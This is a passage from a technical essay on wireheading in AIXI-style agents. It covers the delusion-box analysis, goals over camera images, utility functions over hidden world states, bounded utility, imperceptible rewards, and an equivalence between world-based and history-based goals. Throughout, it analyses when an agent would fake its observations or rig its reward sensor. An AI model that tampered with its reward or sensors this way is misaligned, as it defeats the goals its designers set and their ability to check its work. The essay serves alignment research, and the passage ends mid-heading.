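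She also calls the utility-function approach strictly safer than rewards, which seems too strong. A sum of rewards is itself a history-based goal, so a designer can easily write a history-based goal that is just as bad. One commenter on her post asked how we could tell a machine that has only sensory data the difference between real and apparent utility. If the robot's utility function counts images of clean rooms, the robot no longer has a reason to threaten Bob for his button, but it does have a reason to tape a photograph of a clean room over its lens.

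### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the photograph a mathematical form. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. In each cycle the inner environment produces a true observation $o^e$, and the agent receives

$$o = d(o^e)$$

The agent chooses the function $d$. Each of its actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At the start, $d$ passes every observation on unchanged. Taping up the photograph amounts to choosing a constant function that returns the same image of a clean room whatever the true image is. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a narrower version in which the function alters only the reward. For example, a robot that rigs its reward sensor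 to always report 1 has chosen $d(r) = 1$ for every true reward $r$.

Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment can't read the program in the box, so programming the box has no side effects. They also assume that the agent can't die, but drop this assumption later in the paper. Hutter expected AIXI to leave its reward signal alone in order to survive, a reason that an immortal agent lacks.

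They then compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions. For each agent they present a numbered statement and an "argument", and warn that most of these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, likewise describes the arguments about the box as incomplete proofs in formal notation. He adds that the arguments don't depend on AIXI's particular prior and apply to any agent that plans this way.

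#### The reward-seeker

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each observation and wants as much reward as possible over a fixed number of future steps. If the box exists, the agent can program it to report a reward of 1 every time.

Let $P(DB)$ be the agent's probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. An agent that tries to use the box gets 1 per step if the box is there. If the box isn't there, it gets at least 0. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least $P(DB)$. An agent that ignores the box gets $r$ if the box is there and at most 1 if it isn't, so it can expect at most $P(DB)\,r + 1 - P(DB)$. Trying the box is certainly better when

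$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,r + 1 - P(DB)$$

Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ on the left gives $P(DB)\,(2 - r) > 1$, and therefore

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.8, it will do so by the time it is 83% sure. Raising the reward for honest work makes the agent more cautious, but unless honest work already earns the maximum, the agent will always use the box at some probability short of certainty.

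The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, because it assumes the worst case for the box, where a failed attempt earns nothing and a world without a box gives the maximum reward. If honest work instead earns $r$ in both kinds of world, the agent switches as soon as $P(DB)$ exceeds $r$, which is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second.

The algebra is sound, but it is less certain how $P(DB)$ gets that high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment enough to be as confident as the argument requires. Their result therefore covers what a reward-seeker does once it strongly suspects that it can rewrite its inputs, but not how soon a real system would come to suspect this.

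#### The goal-seeker

The trouble may come from having a reward signal at all. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent instead has a built-in utility function that depends only on its observations. The function returns 1 when the observations show that the agent has reached its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success.

The agent can work out the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. Call its length $n$. It can then have the box play exactly that sequence, which is worth at least $P(DB) \cdot 2^{-n}$. If reaching the goal honestly takes $\ell$ steps, doing so is worth at most $2^{-\ell}$. The agent uses the box no later than when

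$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n - \ell}$$

Suppose a single image of a spotless room satisfies the robot's goal, and cleaning the room takes ten steps. The threshold is then $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. Because the goal-seeker is impatient, it will cheat on much less evidence than the reward-seeker, and the longer cleaning takes, the less evidence it needs. It stays honest only if using the box would save no time.

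#### The prediction-seeker

The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out at least half of the weight on the programs it still considers possible. It therefore makes roughly $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes before it settles on the true environment, where $w$ is that environment's prior weight.

An example with invented numbers shows why this leads the agent to the box. Suppose the programs containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/8, and the true environment, which is one of them, has a weight of $2^{-30}$. The agent needs about 3 mistakes to become convinced that there is a box, but about 30 to learn everything that goes on behind it. It can therefore avoid all further mistakes long before it understands the world, by having the box show a blank screen forever.

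Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information. It can change the reward and let the rest of the observation through. The other two agents have to replace what they would have seen with observations of their own making, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes these two agents more like humans.

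### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

The fourth agent wants to learn about its environment. Its utility, measured at some distant future step, is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history $h$. The more prior weight the agent has ruled out by then, the higher its utility.

Suppose eight equally weighted programs remain. All of them contain a delusion box, and they differ only in which of three closed cupboards are full. If the agent sets the box to play a film, it already knows what the film will show, and all eight programs predict the same images, so watching it rules none of them out. The same is true of anything else the agent sets the box to show, however elaborate. Opening one cupboard leaves four programs, and opening all three leaves one.

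In short, Ring and Orseau argue that using the box can't push $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all the environments that contain one, whereas looking at the inner environment can bring it down towards the weight of the true environment alone. They claim only that an idealised knowledge-seeker, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment, won't use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly but do not prove it.

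The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker both have history-based goals, since the probability of an observation depends on the actions that came before it. The prediction-seeker still uses the box, so basing goals on histories instead of rewards is not enough to protect an agent from deluding itself. The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because of its particular goal, and most designers want their agents to pursue something else.

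Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard replies that such an agent's utility function is very specialised, while designers need a method that works for many different goals. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot would examine the dirt under the sofa but have no reason to remove it.

Combining the goal of gaining knowledge with another goal does not obviously help either. A robot that values both what it learns and the reward it receives for cleaning can have the box set the reward to 1 and leave the camera images unchanged. It will then keep exploring the real world and receive the maximum reward for cleaning, even though the room is still filthy.

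The knowledge-seeker favours observations it can't predict, and random noise never becomes predictable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that in environments with real randomness, such an agent gets distracted by the noise and stops trying to work out which environment it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, shows this in a simple grid world where a tile next to the agent's starting position emits random observations. Two agents that seek unpredictable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly.

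A third agent in the same experiment ignored the tile and explored normally. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed this type of agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* so that it would not count noise as information. It values changes in its beliefs about which environment it is in, and watching noise doesn't change those beliefs. This removes the attraction to noise, but the agent still cares only about knowledge.

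### Goals over camera images

A delusion box gives the agent complete control over its inputs, and a designer might hope to prevent that. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, a 2019 forum post, Alex Turner argues that goals about observations would go wrong even if we could rule out wireheading. He considers an agent that plans far ahead, can't see the whole world at once, and has a reward function that depends only on what it currently sees.

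Turner generously assumes that the designer has a reward function that takes an image from the agent's camera and returns the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give it after long reflection. But an image doesn't contain enough information for even a perfect judge to grade it properly, because many different states of the world produce the same image. Whether a completely black image is good depends on what else is going on. An image of people dying is terrible if the deaths are real and much less so if someone made it in Photoshop.

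The designer might give up on judging images correctly and just choose rewards that lead to the right behaviour, but which rewards do this depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the reward is the number of blue pixels in the image. We might expect the agent to seek out blue objects, and in some environments it can do no better. In others, it can show itself a solid blue image forever. A commenter gave an example without fake images, in which we want a robot to gather all the blue blocks in a room, so we reward it for seeing blue. This may work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks. But if it also has a brush and blue paint, it can paint the room and leave the blocks scattered, even though its camera still shows the scene accurately.

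Turner infers that alignment is a property of a reward function in a particular environment. This makes the designer's job much harder, because she can't know whether a reward function is safe without knowing every way the agent could string together high-scoring images. In reply to a question, he made the stronger claim that some classes of reward function may contain no good choice at all. His example is rewards that are a weighted sum of the camera's red, green and blue values. He thinks giving AIXI any of these, except the one that is zero everywhere, "leads to doom". He gives no proof, but it is hard to think of a weighted sum of colours that would make a powerful agent do what we want.

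Turner lists several limits to the argument. It still applies to rewards that grade the last few images together, provided the number of images isn't extremely large, but richer observations probably ease the problem. The problem disappears if each observation reveals the entire state of the world, because the designer can then give low scores to the states she dislikes, including those in which the robot has covered its lens. Turner relies here on a theorem that, in deterministic worlds with finitely many states, there is a reward function whose only optimal policy is a desirable one. He also exempts methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations instead of single ones.

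Turner no longer endorses the post, because it treats a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. He now thinks that reward shapes a system's internal circuits during training, and that the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. This is a serious objection to applying the argument directly to trained systems, but it doesn't affect the argument about AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

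Grading whole sequences gives the designer more information to use. A utility function over histories could give a lower score to a robot whose earlier images show it carrying a photograph towards its lens. But if the robot never looks under the sofa, and the dust there never affects anything it sees, its history will be the same with or without the dust. Every utility function over histories must then give the clean room and the dirty room the same score.

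## Goals about the hidden state of the world

A goal that scores a dusty room lower than a clean one that looks the same must depend on something besides the history. It can depend on the work tapes of the candidate programs already in AIXI's world model. One program's tape may record dust under the sofa while another's does not. The agent can compute what each tape would contain, score the hidden state it describes, and average the scores, weighted by the programs' probabilities.

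### Moving the score inside the sum

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, turned this idea into a formula. He was responding to Heinisch, whose utility function over histories can penalise actions that look like tampering. Mennen objected that the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty, so the penalty would have to be perfect. He instead used a utility function of the environment's program and the agent's actions, $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$. Together these determine everything that happens, so the function can depend on any fact about the world.

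AIXI's formula has no obvious place for such a function, because the goal stands outside the sum over programs:

$$\big[\, r(o_k) + \cdots + r(o_m) \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Outside the sum there is no particular $q$ to score. But every program in the sum outputs the same observations, so the bracket has the same value for all of them, and we can move it inside without changing the result. Each term then belongs to a single program, and Mennen replaces the rewards with $u$:

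$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The observations no longer appear in the goal, but they still determine which programs remain in the sum, and the agent can still base its later actions on them.

An invented example shows why a robot with a goal about the hidden state would look at the floor rather than at a photograph of it. Water has spilled in either the kitchen or the hall, and the robot has two equally long candidate programs, one for each case. In the first cycle it can look around or tape a photograph of a dry floor over its lens. In the second it can mop one room. The utility $u$ is 1 if no water remains at the end and 0 otherwise. If the robot looks, the image rules out one program, so it mops the right room and scores 1. If it tapes up the photograph, both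 programs return the same image and both stay in the inner sum. Whichever room it then mops, $u$ is 1 in one program and 0 in the other, so its expected utility is 1/2. A robot that earned a point for every image of a dry floor would choose the photograph, which guarantees the point in both cycles.

Mennen's agent needs no rule against tampering here. The photograph leaves the water in place and hides the information the robot needs to remove it. Mennen concludes that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading". He is right about the direct incentive, since a fake image doesn't increase $u$. However, his objection to Heinisch also applies to his own proposal, because the agent will exploit any flaw in $u$. If $u$ counts only the dust on the floor, the robot may blow the dust onto the shelves.

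In Mennen's account, $u$ only needs to compute everything that happens in a program and evaluate how desirable it is. This is hard for the designer, who must also find the dust in programs she has never seen. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post on his work with Hutter, Cole Wyeth doubts that it is easy to write down a utility function for AIXI that is both safe and useful.

### Why the utility has to be bounded

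Mennen assumes that $u$ is bounded, meaning there is a fixed limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 satisfies this automatically, because its total reward over $m$ cycles can't exceed $m$. A utility function that counts the paperclips in the universe has no such limit, so the sum over programs may fail to converge.

The problem is that a program's utility can grow much faster than its weight falls. Writing $10^{10^{10}}$ in place of 10 may lengthen a program by a few dozen bits. Its weight then falls by a factor of perhaps a trillion, but the number of paperclips rises by a factor with ten billion digits.

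De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves a general result for utility functions that depend only on what the agent observes. He lists all programs that may output a number and defines $B(n)$ as the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program, he constructs an environment that reproduces the agent's history so far and then delivers observations whose utility is at least the program's output.

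He assumes that the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that some computable function sets a minimum for these probabilities. The probabilities of the constructed environments therefore can't shrink fast enough to offset the growth of $B$. Infinitely many of these environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum doesn't converge. Gathering more evidence doesn't help, because the construction works for any history.

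If the utility function is computable and unbounded above, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility, so the agent has no way to choose between them. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, had already studied a simpler model in which the environment is a function from numbers to numbers. In that model, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

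The 2009 theorem doesn't directly cover Mennen's $u$, which isn't a function of observations. De Blanc thought his focus on observations was perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption. He compared it to assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends rather than the people themselves. He wrote that without this assumption, convergence depends on the particular utility function.

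The weighted sum does converge for some unbounded utility functions of the program. Suppose that for each sufficiently large $n$, one program of $n$ bits has utility $n$, and all other programs have utility zero. The sum then can't exceed $\sum n\,2^{-n} = 2$. But this function scores arbitrary pieces of code, and nobody would want it as a goal. With a goal like the number of paperclips, de Blanc's construction again makes the sum diverge, using environments that contain enormous numbers of paperclips instead of ones that deliver valuable observations.

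De Blanc also considered uncomputable utility functions and a smaller set of environments, but suggested that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution. The program weights add up to at most 1, so a bounded $u$ always gives a finite sum. But extra paperclips must then eventually matter very little. If $n$ paperclips have a utility of $n/(n+1000)$, the first thousand add 0.5, and all the paperclips after the first million together add less than 0.001.

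### The agent that waits forever

Boundedness is enough if the agent acts a fixed number of times. If the agent has no final cycle, Hutter has it look ahead a large but finite number of steps. Mennen found this unsatisfactory for his own agent because $u$ would then not depend on actions after the horizon, even though those actions help determine what happens.

Removing the horizon allows goals for which no policy is best, such as the one in Wyeth and Hutter's example, where acting later always gives more utility. Mennen had already used the same example to show what his own agent would do. The utility is $1 - 1/n$ if the agent first chooses action $b$ at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Because no policy is best, the formula has to compare actions by their suprema, the least upper bounds on the values of the policies that start with each action. At step 10, choosing $b$ gives 0.9, while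 waiting has a supremum of 1. Waiting also has the higher supremum at every later step, so the agent waits forever and gets a utility of 0.

Mennen's remedy is also a continuity condition, here on sequences of actions. If a series of action sequences matches a target sequence for more and more steps, their utilities must approach the target's utility. In the example, the sequences that wait until step 10, 100 and 1,000 to choose $b$ match endless waiting for longer each time, and their utilities approach 1. But endless waiting has utility 0, so this $u$ violates the condition.

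Mennen proves that if $u$ is bounded and continuous in this sense, a best policy exists and his agent follows it. The proof compares the agent's policy with a sequence of policies whose average utility approaches the supremum and which agree with the agent's policy for longer and longer. The utilities may take a very long time to settle for some programs, but the total weight of those programs shrinks towards zero and, because $u$ is bounded, so does their effect on the average.

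Continuity excludes some goals that people might want. Suppose the robot gets 1 for keeping a room clean forever and 0 if it ever fails. A robot that first fails at step 1,000,000 gets 0, the same as one that first fails at step 1,000, even though its behaviour matches perfect cleaning for much longer. The designer can restore continuity by making later failures count less, but that changes the goal.

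For those who dislike the condition, Mennen suggests that at the first step, the agent pick any policy whose expected utility is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, and follow it forever. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a policy that first chooses $b$ at step 1,001 qualifies. The agent has to stick with its first choice because it could keep putting off $b$ if it picked a new policy at every step.

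### Hibbard's dogs

Hibbard had already proposed a design closer to something one could build. He noticed that he cared about his dogs even when they were out of sight. He was confident they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He judged that they were reasonably happy from his mental model of the house, which he had built from past observations. Watching a film would change what he saw, but he would use it to update his model of a make-believe world, and it wouldn't make him think the dogs were any happier.

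Hibbard's agent does the same in two stages. It first finds the most probable model of its environment, given its history $h$:

$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The candidates here are stochastic programs, which contain chance events. $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ given the actions in $h$. One of Hibbard's examples is a model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Under this model, the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$.

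Suppose a rival model, a fair coin, is two bits shorter. It gives the same observations a probability of 0.125, and its shorter length multiplies its relative score by four, so it easily scores higher than the biased model. After ten observations with eight 1s, however, the biased model gives the data almost seven times the probability that the fair coin does, which outweighs the factor of four.

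In the second stage, the agent uses the chosen model to infer the hidden states. If $z$ is a possible history of those states, the utility of $h$ is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \hat{q})\; u_{\hat{q}}(h, z)$$

For instance, if the model assigns a 95% probability to the dogs being content and 5% to their being distressed, and these states are worth 1 and 0 respectively, then the utility is 0.95. A recording of happy dogs would not increase the utility, as long as the model correctly represented it as a recording.

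#### A variable the agent never sees

Hibbard tested the design on two small environments. Each contains three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which can be true or false. In the first environment they change as follows:

- $s$ becomes true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01 the result is reversed.
- $r$ takes the previous value of $s$.
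- $v$ takes the previous value of $r$.

The agent normally observes $s$ and $v$, but it can replace both observations with values it chooses, a simple form of delusion box. At each step, it earns 1 if one of its actions matches $r$, the variable it never observes, and 0 otherwise.

During a training period, the agent explores to learn a model. Hibbard argues that it will very probably learn the true rules. When the agent leaves its observations alone, it usually sees a pattern that repeats every seven steps. Two variables aren't enough to produce this pattern, so there must be a third. If the agent covers its observations for a few steps and then looks again, the pattern has usually continued unaffected, so covering the observations doesn't stop the environment.

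After training, an agent that keeps observing $s$ can match $r$ every time, because $r$ is the value of $s$ that it saw one step earlier. If it starts faking its observations, it is still certain of $r$ at the next step and 99% sure for the two steps after that. Its accuracy then declines as the possible reversals accumulate. After about a hundred steps it is 66% sure, and in the long run it can do no better than chance. Faking the observations brings no offsetting benefit, and Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't do it.

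#### A variable the agent can see

In the second environment, the goal is about a variable the agent can observe. The variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 if its previous action matches the present value of $s$, so it has to predict one step ahead. It can do this perfectly for three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, which gives an expected utility per step of

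$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

If the agent keeps replacing its observation with a fake one, it loses track of $s$ and its expected utility falls to 0.5. It could easily make the fake observation match its action, but this would not raise its expected utility, because the goal refers to $s$ in the model.

Hibbard explains both results by saying that a model-based agent needs accurate estimates of the hidden state. But his examples reward the agent for matching a hidden variable, so accurate estimates directly increase its utility, which isn't true of many other goals. If a robot wants a clean floor and is 90% sure that it has one, its utility is 0.9. If it looks, it expects a utility of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which still averages 0.9. Looking helps only if the robot can act on what it finds. A robot that has finished its work may have no reason to keep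 its camera uncovered, but it gains nothing by covering it with the photograph.

### One model or all of them

Both designs score the hidden state of a modelled world, but Mennen averages over every program that fits the history, while Hibbard uses only the most probable one. This difference can change what an agent does. Suppose a robot scores a clean floor as 1 and a dirty floor as 0, and is 60% confident in a model where the floor is clean and 40% confident in one where it is dirty. Mopping guarantees a clean floor but causes wear that lowers the score by 0.1. Averaged over both models, mopping scores 0.9 and doing nothing scores 0.6, so the robot mops. If it uses only the most probable model, it treats the floor as certainly clean, so doing nothing scores 1 and the robot doesn't mop, despite the 40% chance that the floor is dirty.

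Hibbard's agent can still be uncertain, since its one model may assign probabilities to many hidden states. A model that allows for both a clean floor and a dirty one would solve the problem in this example. But the agent ignores any possibility that appears only in a rival model. It also has no reason to test its model against the rivals, so Hibbard has to motivate learning separately. He does this with a training period, and suggests that in many real settings the agent should keep mixing some exploration into its later behaviour. Mennen's agent needs no such addition, for the same reason AIXI needs no curiosity bonus.

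The great advantage of a single model is that we can compute with it. Hibbard shows that his utility function is computable if the model comes from a suitable finite class and the agent accepts an approximately best model. The agent also has only one model to search for the things its goal refers to, whereas using Mennen's $u$ requires finding them in every program.

Hibbard acknowledges that his examples show that agents can avoid deluding themselves, but don't prove it for any broad class of agents. He also notes that even the agent in his first example could learn the wrong model by coincidence. If the rare reversals of $s$ happened to occur when the agent took a certain action, it might conclude that the action caused them.

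The goal must also begin as a description, such as "the variable that is not observed", which the agent later matches to part of its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep searching. Hibbard therefore doesn't expect the method to work in arbitrary environments, but thinks designers know enough about the physical world to make it work there. The argument that the agent will keep observing also assumes that the environment is partly random. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model, it can predict everything without observing, so it no longer places a higher value on real observations.

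### When an agent can learn what it cannot see

Mennen's agent can care about dust that never affects its observations, but no evidence will ever change how the program that includes the dust compares with the one that doesn't. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, investigates which goals about unseen things an agent can learn to pursue well. In one example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity that saves someone in Africa. She may never see the result, but someone could check whether it happened.

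Kosoy first shows how learning fails when an agent's observations give it no information about its reward. The agent has two actions, one leading to a hidden state with reward 1 and the other to a hidden state with reward 0, but it doesn't know which is which. It receives the same observation at every step. No mistake is permanent, because the agent can switch actions at any time, but it can never find out which action is better.

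The usual measure of failure is regret, the gap between what the agent can expect to earn and what it could earn if it knew the true environment from the start. Suppose that the first state has reward 1/2, both possibilities are equally likely, and a reward $t$ steps in the future is weighted by $0.9^t$. The informed agent earns 1/2 and then 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5. The uninformed agent expects 1/2 at every step, however long it acts, for a total of 5.

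Kosoy keeps the hidden reward and restricts what it can depend on, instead of replacing it with its expected value given the history, which is always 1/2 here. The replacement would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged, but it would also give the informed agent 1/2 at every step. The regret would then disappear from the calculation even though the agent would be no better at its task.

#### States defined by their consequences

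Kosoy compares the goal in this example to caring about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster when that condition has no effect on how the world behaves. To fix this, Kosoy proposes assigning rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies the probability of each sequence of observations under every possible policy. If no policy could distinguish two hidden states, they correspond to the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. A room with dust under the sofa therefore counts as different from a clean one if the robot could move the sofa and look, even if it never does.

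Kosoy requires the reward function to be continuous, so that what would happen in the very distant future can change the reward only slightly. The function must also be affine, which means that if a state is indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward is the average of theirs.

Kosoy's first theorem connects these rewards to experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces. The average score of any such experiment, as a function of the state in which it begins, is a reward function of the required kind. Conversely, every reward function of this kind is the average score of some experiment, though the score from a single run may be far from the reward.

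The experiment may also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser that pulls levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box and hears sounds that give clues about the result. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery thrash and ruins the paperclips. The agent must therefore open the shutter often enough to learn which levers work, but keep it closed most of the time so that it has any paperclips.

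#### How well such an agent can do

Kosoy's second theorem bounds an agent's regret in a simpler setting. The agent can see which state it is in, but only as a label, and it doesn't know what the label implies. In the post's example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball's colour but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to experiment to find out.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the experiment for estimating the reward has a limited average length. It also assumes that the environment contains no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from. This excludes most environments in which the agent could die.

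The proof in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* uses an algorithm that works in episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Between episodes, it runs the experiment to estimate the reward. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average regret per step approaches zero.

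The theorem's bound on average regret shrinks roughly with the cube root of $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$. When the agent can see its rewards, a similar bound shrinks with the square root. If we ignore logarithmic factors, making $1 - \gamma$ a thousand times smaller cuts the first bound about tenfold and the second about 32-fold. Kosoy warns that these rates describe only the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that in practice learning how the environment works could add more regret than learning the rewards.

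Mennen's agent has no comparable guarantee because, like AIXI, it is optimal only under its prior. Kosoy acknowledges that giving up on learnability would allow rewards for unobservable states, but that this would be a serious loss because the regret analysis would no longer apply.

Kosoy's restriction also determines which fake observations can satisfy the goal. If the robot tapes a photograph over its lens and can later peel it off, the dirty room behind the photograph is a different instrumental state from a clean room, so the photograph doesn't earn the clean room's reward. But if the robot entered a permanent virtual reality that responded to every possible action exactly as a clean room would, nothing it did afterwards could reveal the difference. The two would be the same instrumental state and would have to earn the same reward.

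Mennen's $u$ could still give the real room a higher value than the simulation. Kosoy describes a broader class of reward functions that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state, and these could do the same if the history showed the robot entering the simulation. But allowing these reward functions makes the goal much less informative about behaviour, because any policy can be optimal for some reward function in the class.

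## Turning a goal about the world into a goal about histories

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch gave AIXI a goal about histories, and Mennen answered with a goal about programs. In a follow-up post, Heinisch proved that each design can reproduce the other's behaviour. For any goal about the hidden state of the world, some goal about histories makes the agent choose the same actions, as long as its prior stays fixed.

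A goal about the world can be turned into a goal about histories, even though a goal about histories must assign the same value to a clean room and a dusty one if their histories are the same. An agent with a goal about the world doesn't know which of the two rooms it is in. When it chooses an action, it can only average over the rooms it considers possible, and once we fix the prior, the history determines that average.

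### The lemma and its proof

Let $\nu$ be a hypothesis about the environment and $w_\nu$ its prior weight. For a complete history $h = a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m$, let $\nu(h)$ be the probability that $\nu$ returns the observations in $h$ when the agent takes the actions in $h$. The designer supplies a utility function $u_\nu$ for each hypothesis, and $u_\nu(h)$ is the value of $h$ if $\nu$ were the true environment. Heinisch calls $u_\nu$ an environment-specific utility.

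An agent with these utilities plans as AIXI does, with alternating maxima and sums, but the term it assigns to each complete history is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)\, u_\nu(h)$$

An agent with a single utility function $u$ over histories uses this term instead:

$$u(h) \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)$$

Setting the two terms equal and solving for $u(h)$ gives

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)\, u_\nu(h)}{\sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(h)}$$

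With this choice of $u$, both agents assign the same number to any given complete history. The rest of the planning formula is identical, so they agree on the value of every plan and choose the same actions. If no hypothesis can produce $h$, the denominator is zero, but then $h$ contributes nothing to either agent's calculation, so we can set $u(h)$ to any value. Conversely, a designer who starts with a single $u$ can use it as $u_\nu$ for every hypothesis.

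The fraction $w_\nu\,\nu(h) / \sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(h)$ is the agent's belief in $\nu$ after seeing $h$, so $u(h)$ is the average of the environment-specific utilities, weighted by those beliefs. Hibbard's agent already scored histories in much the same way, except that it averaged over the hidden states of one model instead of over many hypotheses.

It is not surprising that some matching goal exists, since we can always reward doing what a given agent would do. But writing the goal that way requires the designer to know the best policy already, while Heinisch's formula requires only the prior and the value of each outcome in each environment. The lemma also gives precise conditions for a translation that Xu and Hubinger had said works under "reasonable assumptions".

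One of those conditions is that the sums converge. Heinisch pointed out that an ordinary utility function over histories always has a finite expected value if the agent has finitely many possible observations and a finite horizon. But an unbounded goal may not translate into such a function. If the expected number of paperclips diverges for some history, the numerator is infinite and $u(h)$ is undefined.

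### The cleaning robot

To illustrate the formula, suppose the robot can act only once, either cleaning the room or taping a photograph of a clean room over its camera lens. Cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8, and the camera then shows the actual result. After taping, the camera always shows a clean room. The robot has two hypotheses. Under A, which has weight 0.9, taping leaves the room dirty. Under B, which has weight 0.1, taping also cleans the room, perhaps because the tape dispenser is wired to a cleaning system. The designers assign a value of 1 to a clean room and 0 to a dirty one.

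| Action and image | Value under A | Value under B | Translated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, and see a clean room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, and see a dirty room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape, and see a clean room | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both hypotheses give the image after taping a probability of 1, so the score in the last row is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.1$$

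A robot that earns a point for an image of a clean room expects 1 point from taping and 0.8 from cleaning, so it tapes. With the translated goal, it expects 0.1 points from taping and $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$ from cleaning, so it cleans.

The first and last rows contain the same image and differ only in the action. The translated goal can give them different scores because the history includes the robot's action. A goal about images alone can't do this. Let $f$ be any score for images, and suppose the robot can also do nothing, which leaves the room dirty and the image truthful. Taping is worth $f(\text{clean})$, doing nothing is worth $f(\text{dirty})$, and cleaning is worth $0.8\,f(\text{clean}) + 0.2\,f(\text{dirty})$. The value of cleaning is a weighted average of the other two, so no choice of $f$ makes cleaning the uniquely best action.

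### Two hypotheses with the same images

Mennen liked Heinisch's post but objected to how it describes environments. Heinisch's hypotheses are probability distributions over observations, whereas Mennen had used programs because a program also determines what happens out of the agent's sight. His example was a machine that prints zeros on a stretch of tape the agent can't see. He would accept the new version only if a hypothesis and the observations together determined everything that happens in the environment. Heinisch replied that the two versions of AIXI seemed pretty much equivalent to her.

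They are equivalent for predicting observations, but the robot example supports Mennen's view about goals. A and B return the same images with the same probabilities after every action, so as distributions over observations they are a single hypothesis with weight 1, which can have only one $u_\nu$. The designers would then have to work out for themselves that taping is worth 0.1, which the lemma was supposed to provide.

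We can repair this by summing over programs. If $u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is Mennen's utility function, the translated goal is

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)}{\sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

The same proof works, except that programs containing chance events require one more average, over the hidden states each program might be in. Mennen's objection therefore shows that the hypotheses must describe more than the observations, but the equivalence still holds.

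### Beliefs inside the goal

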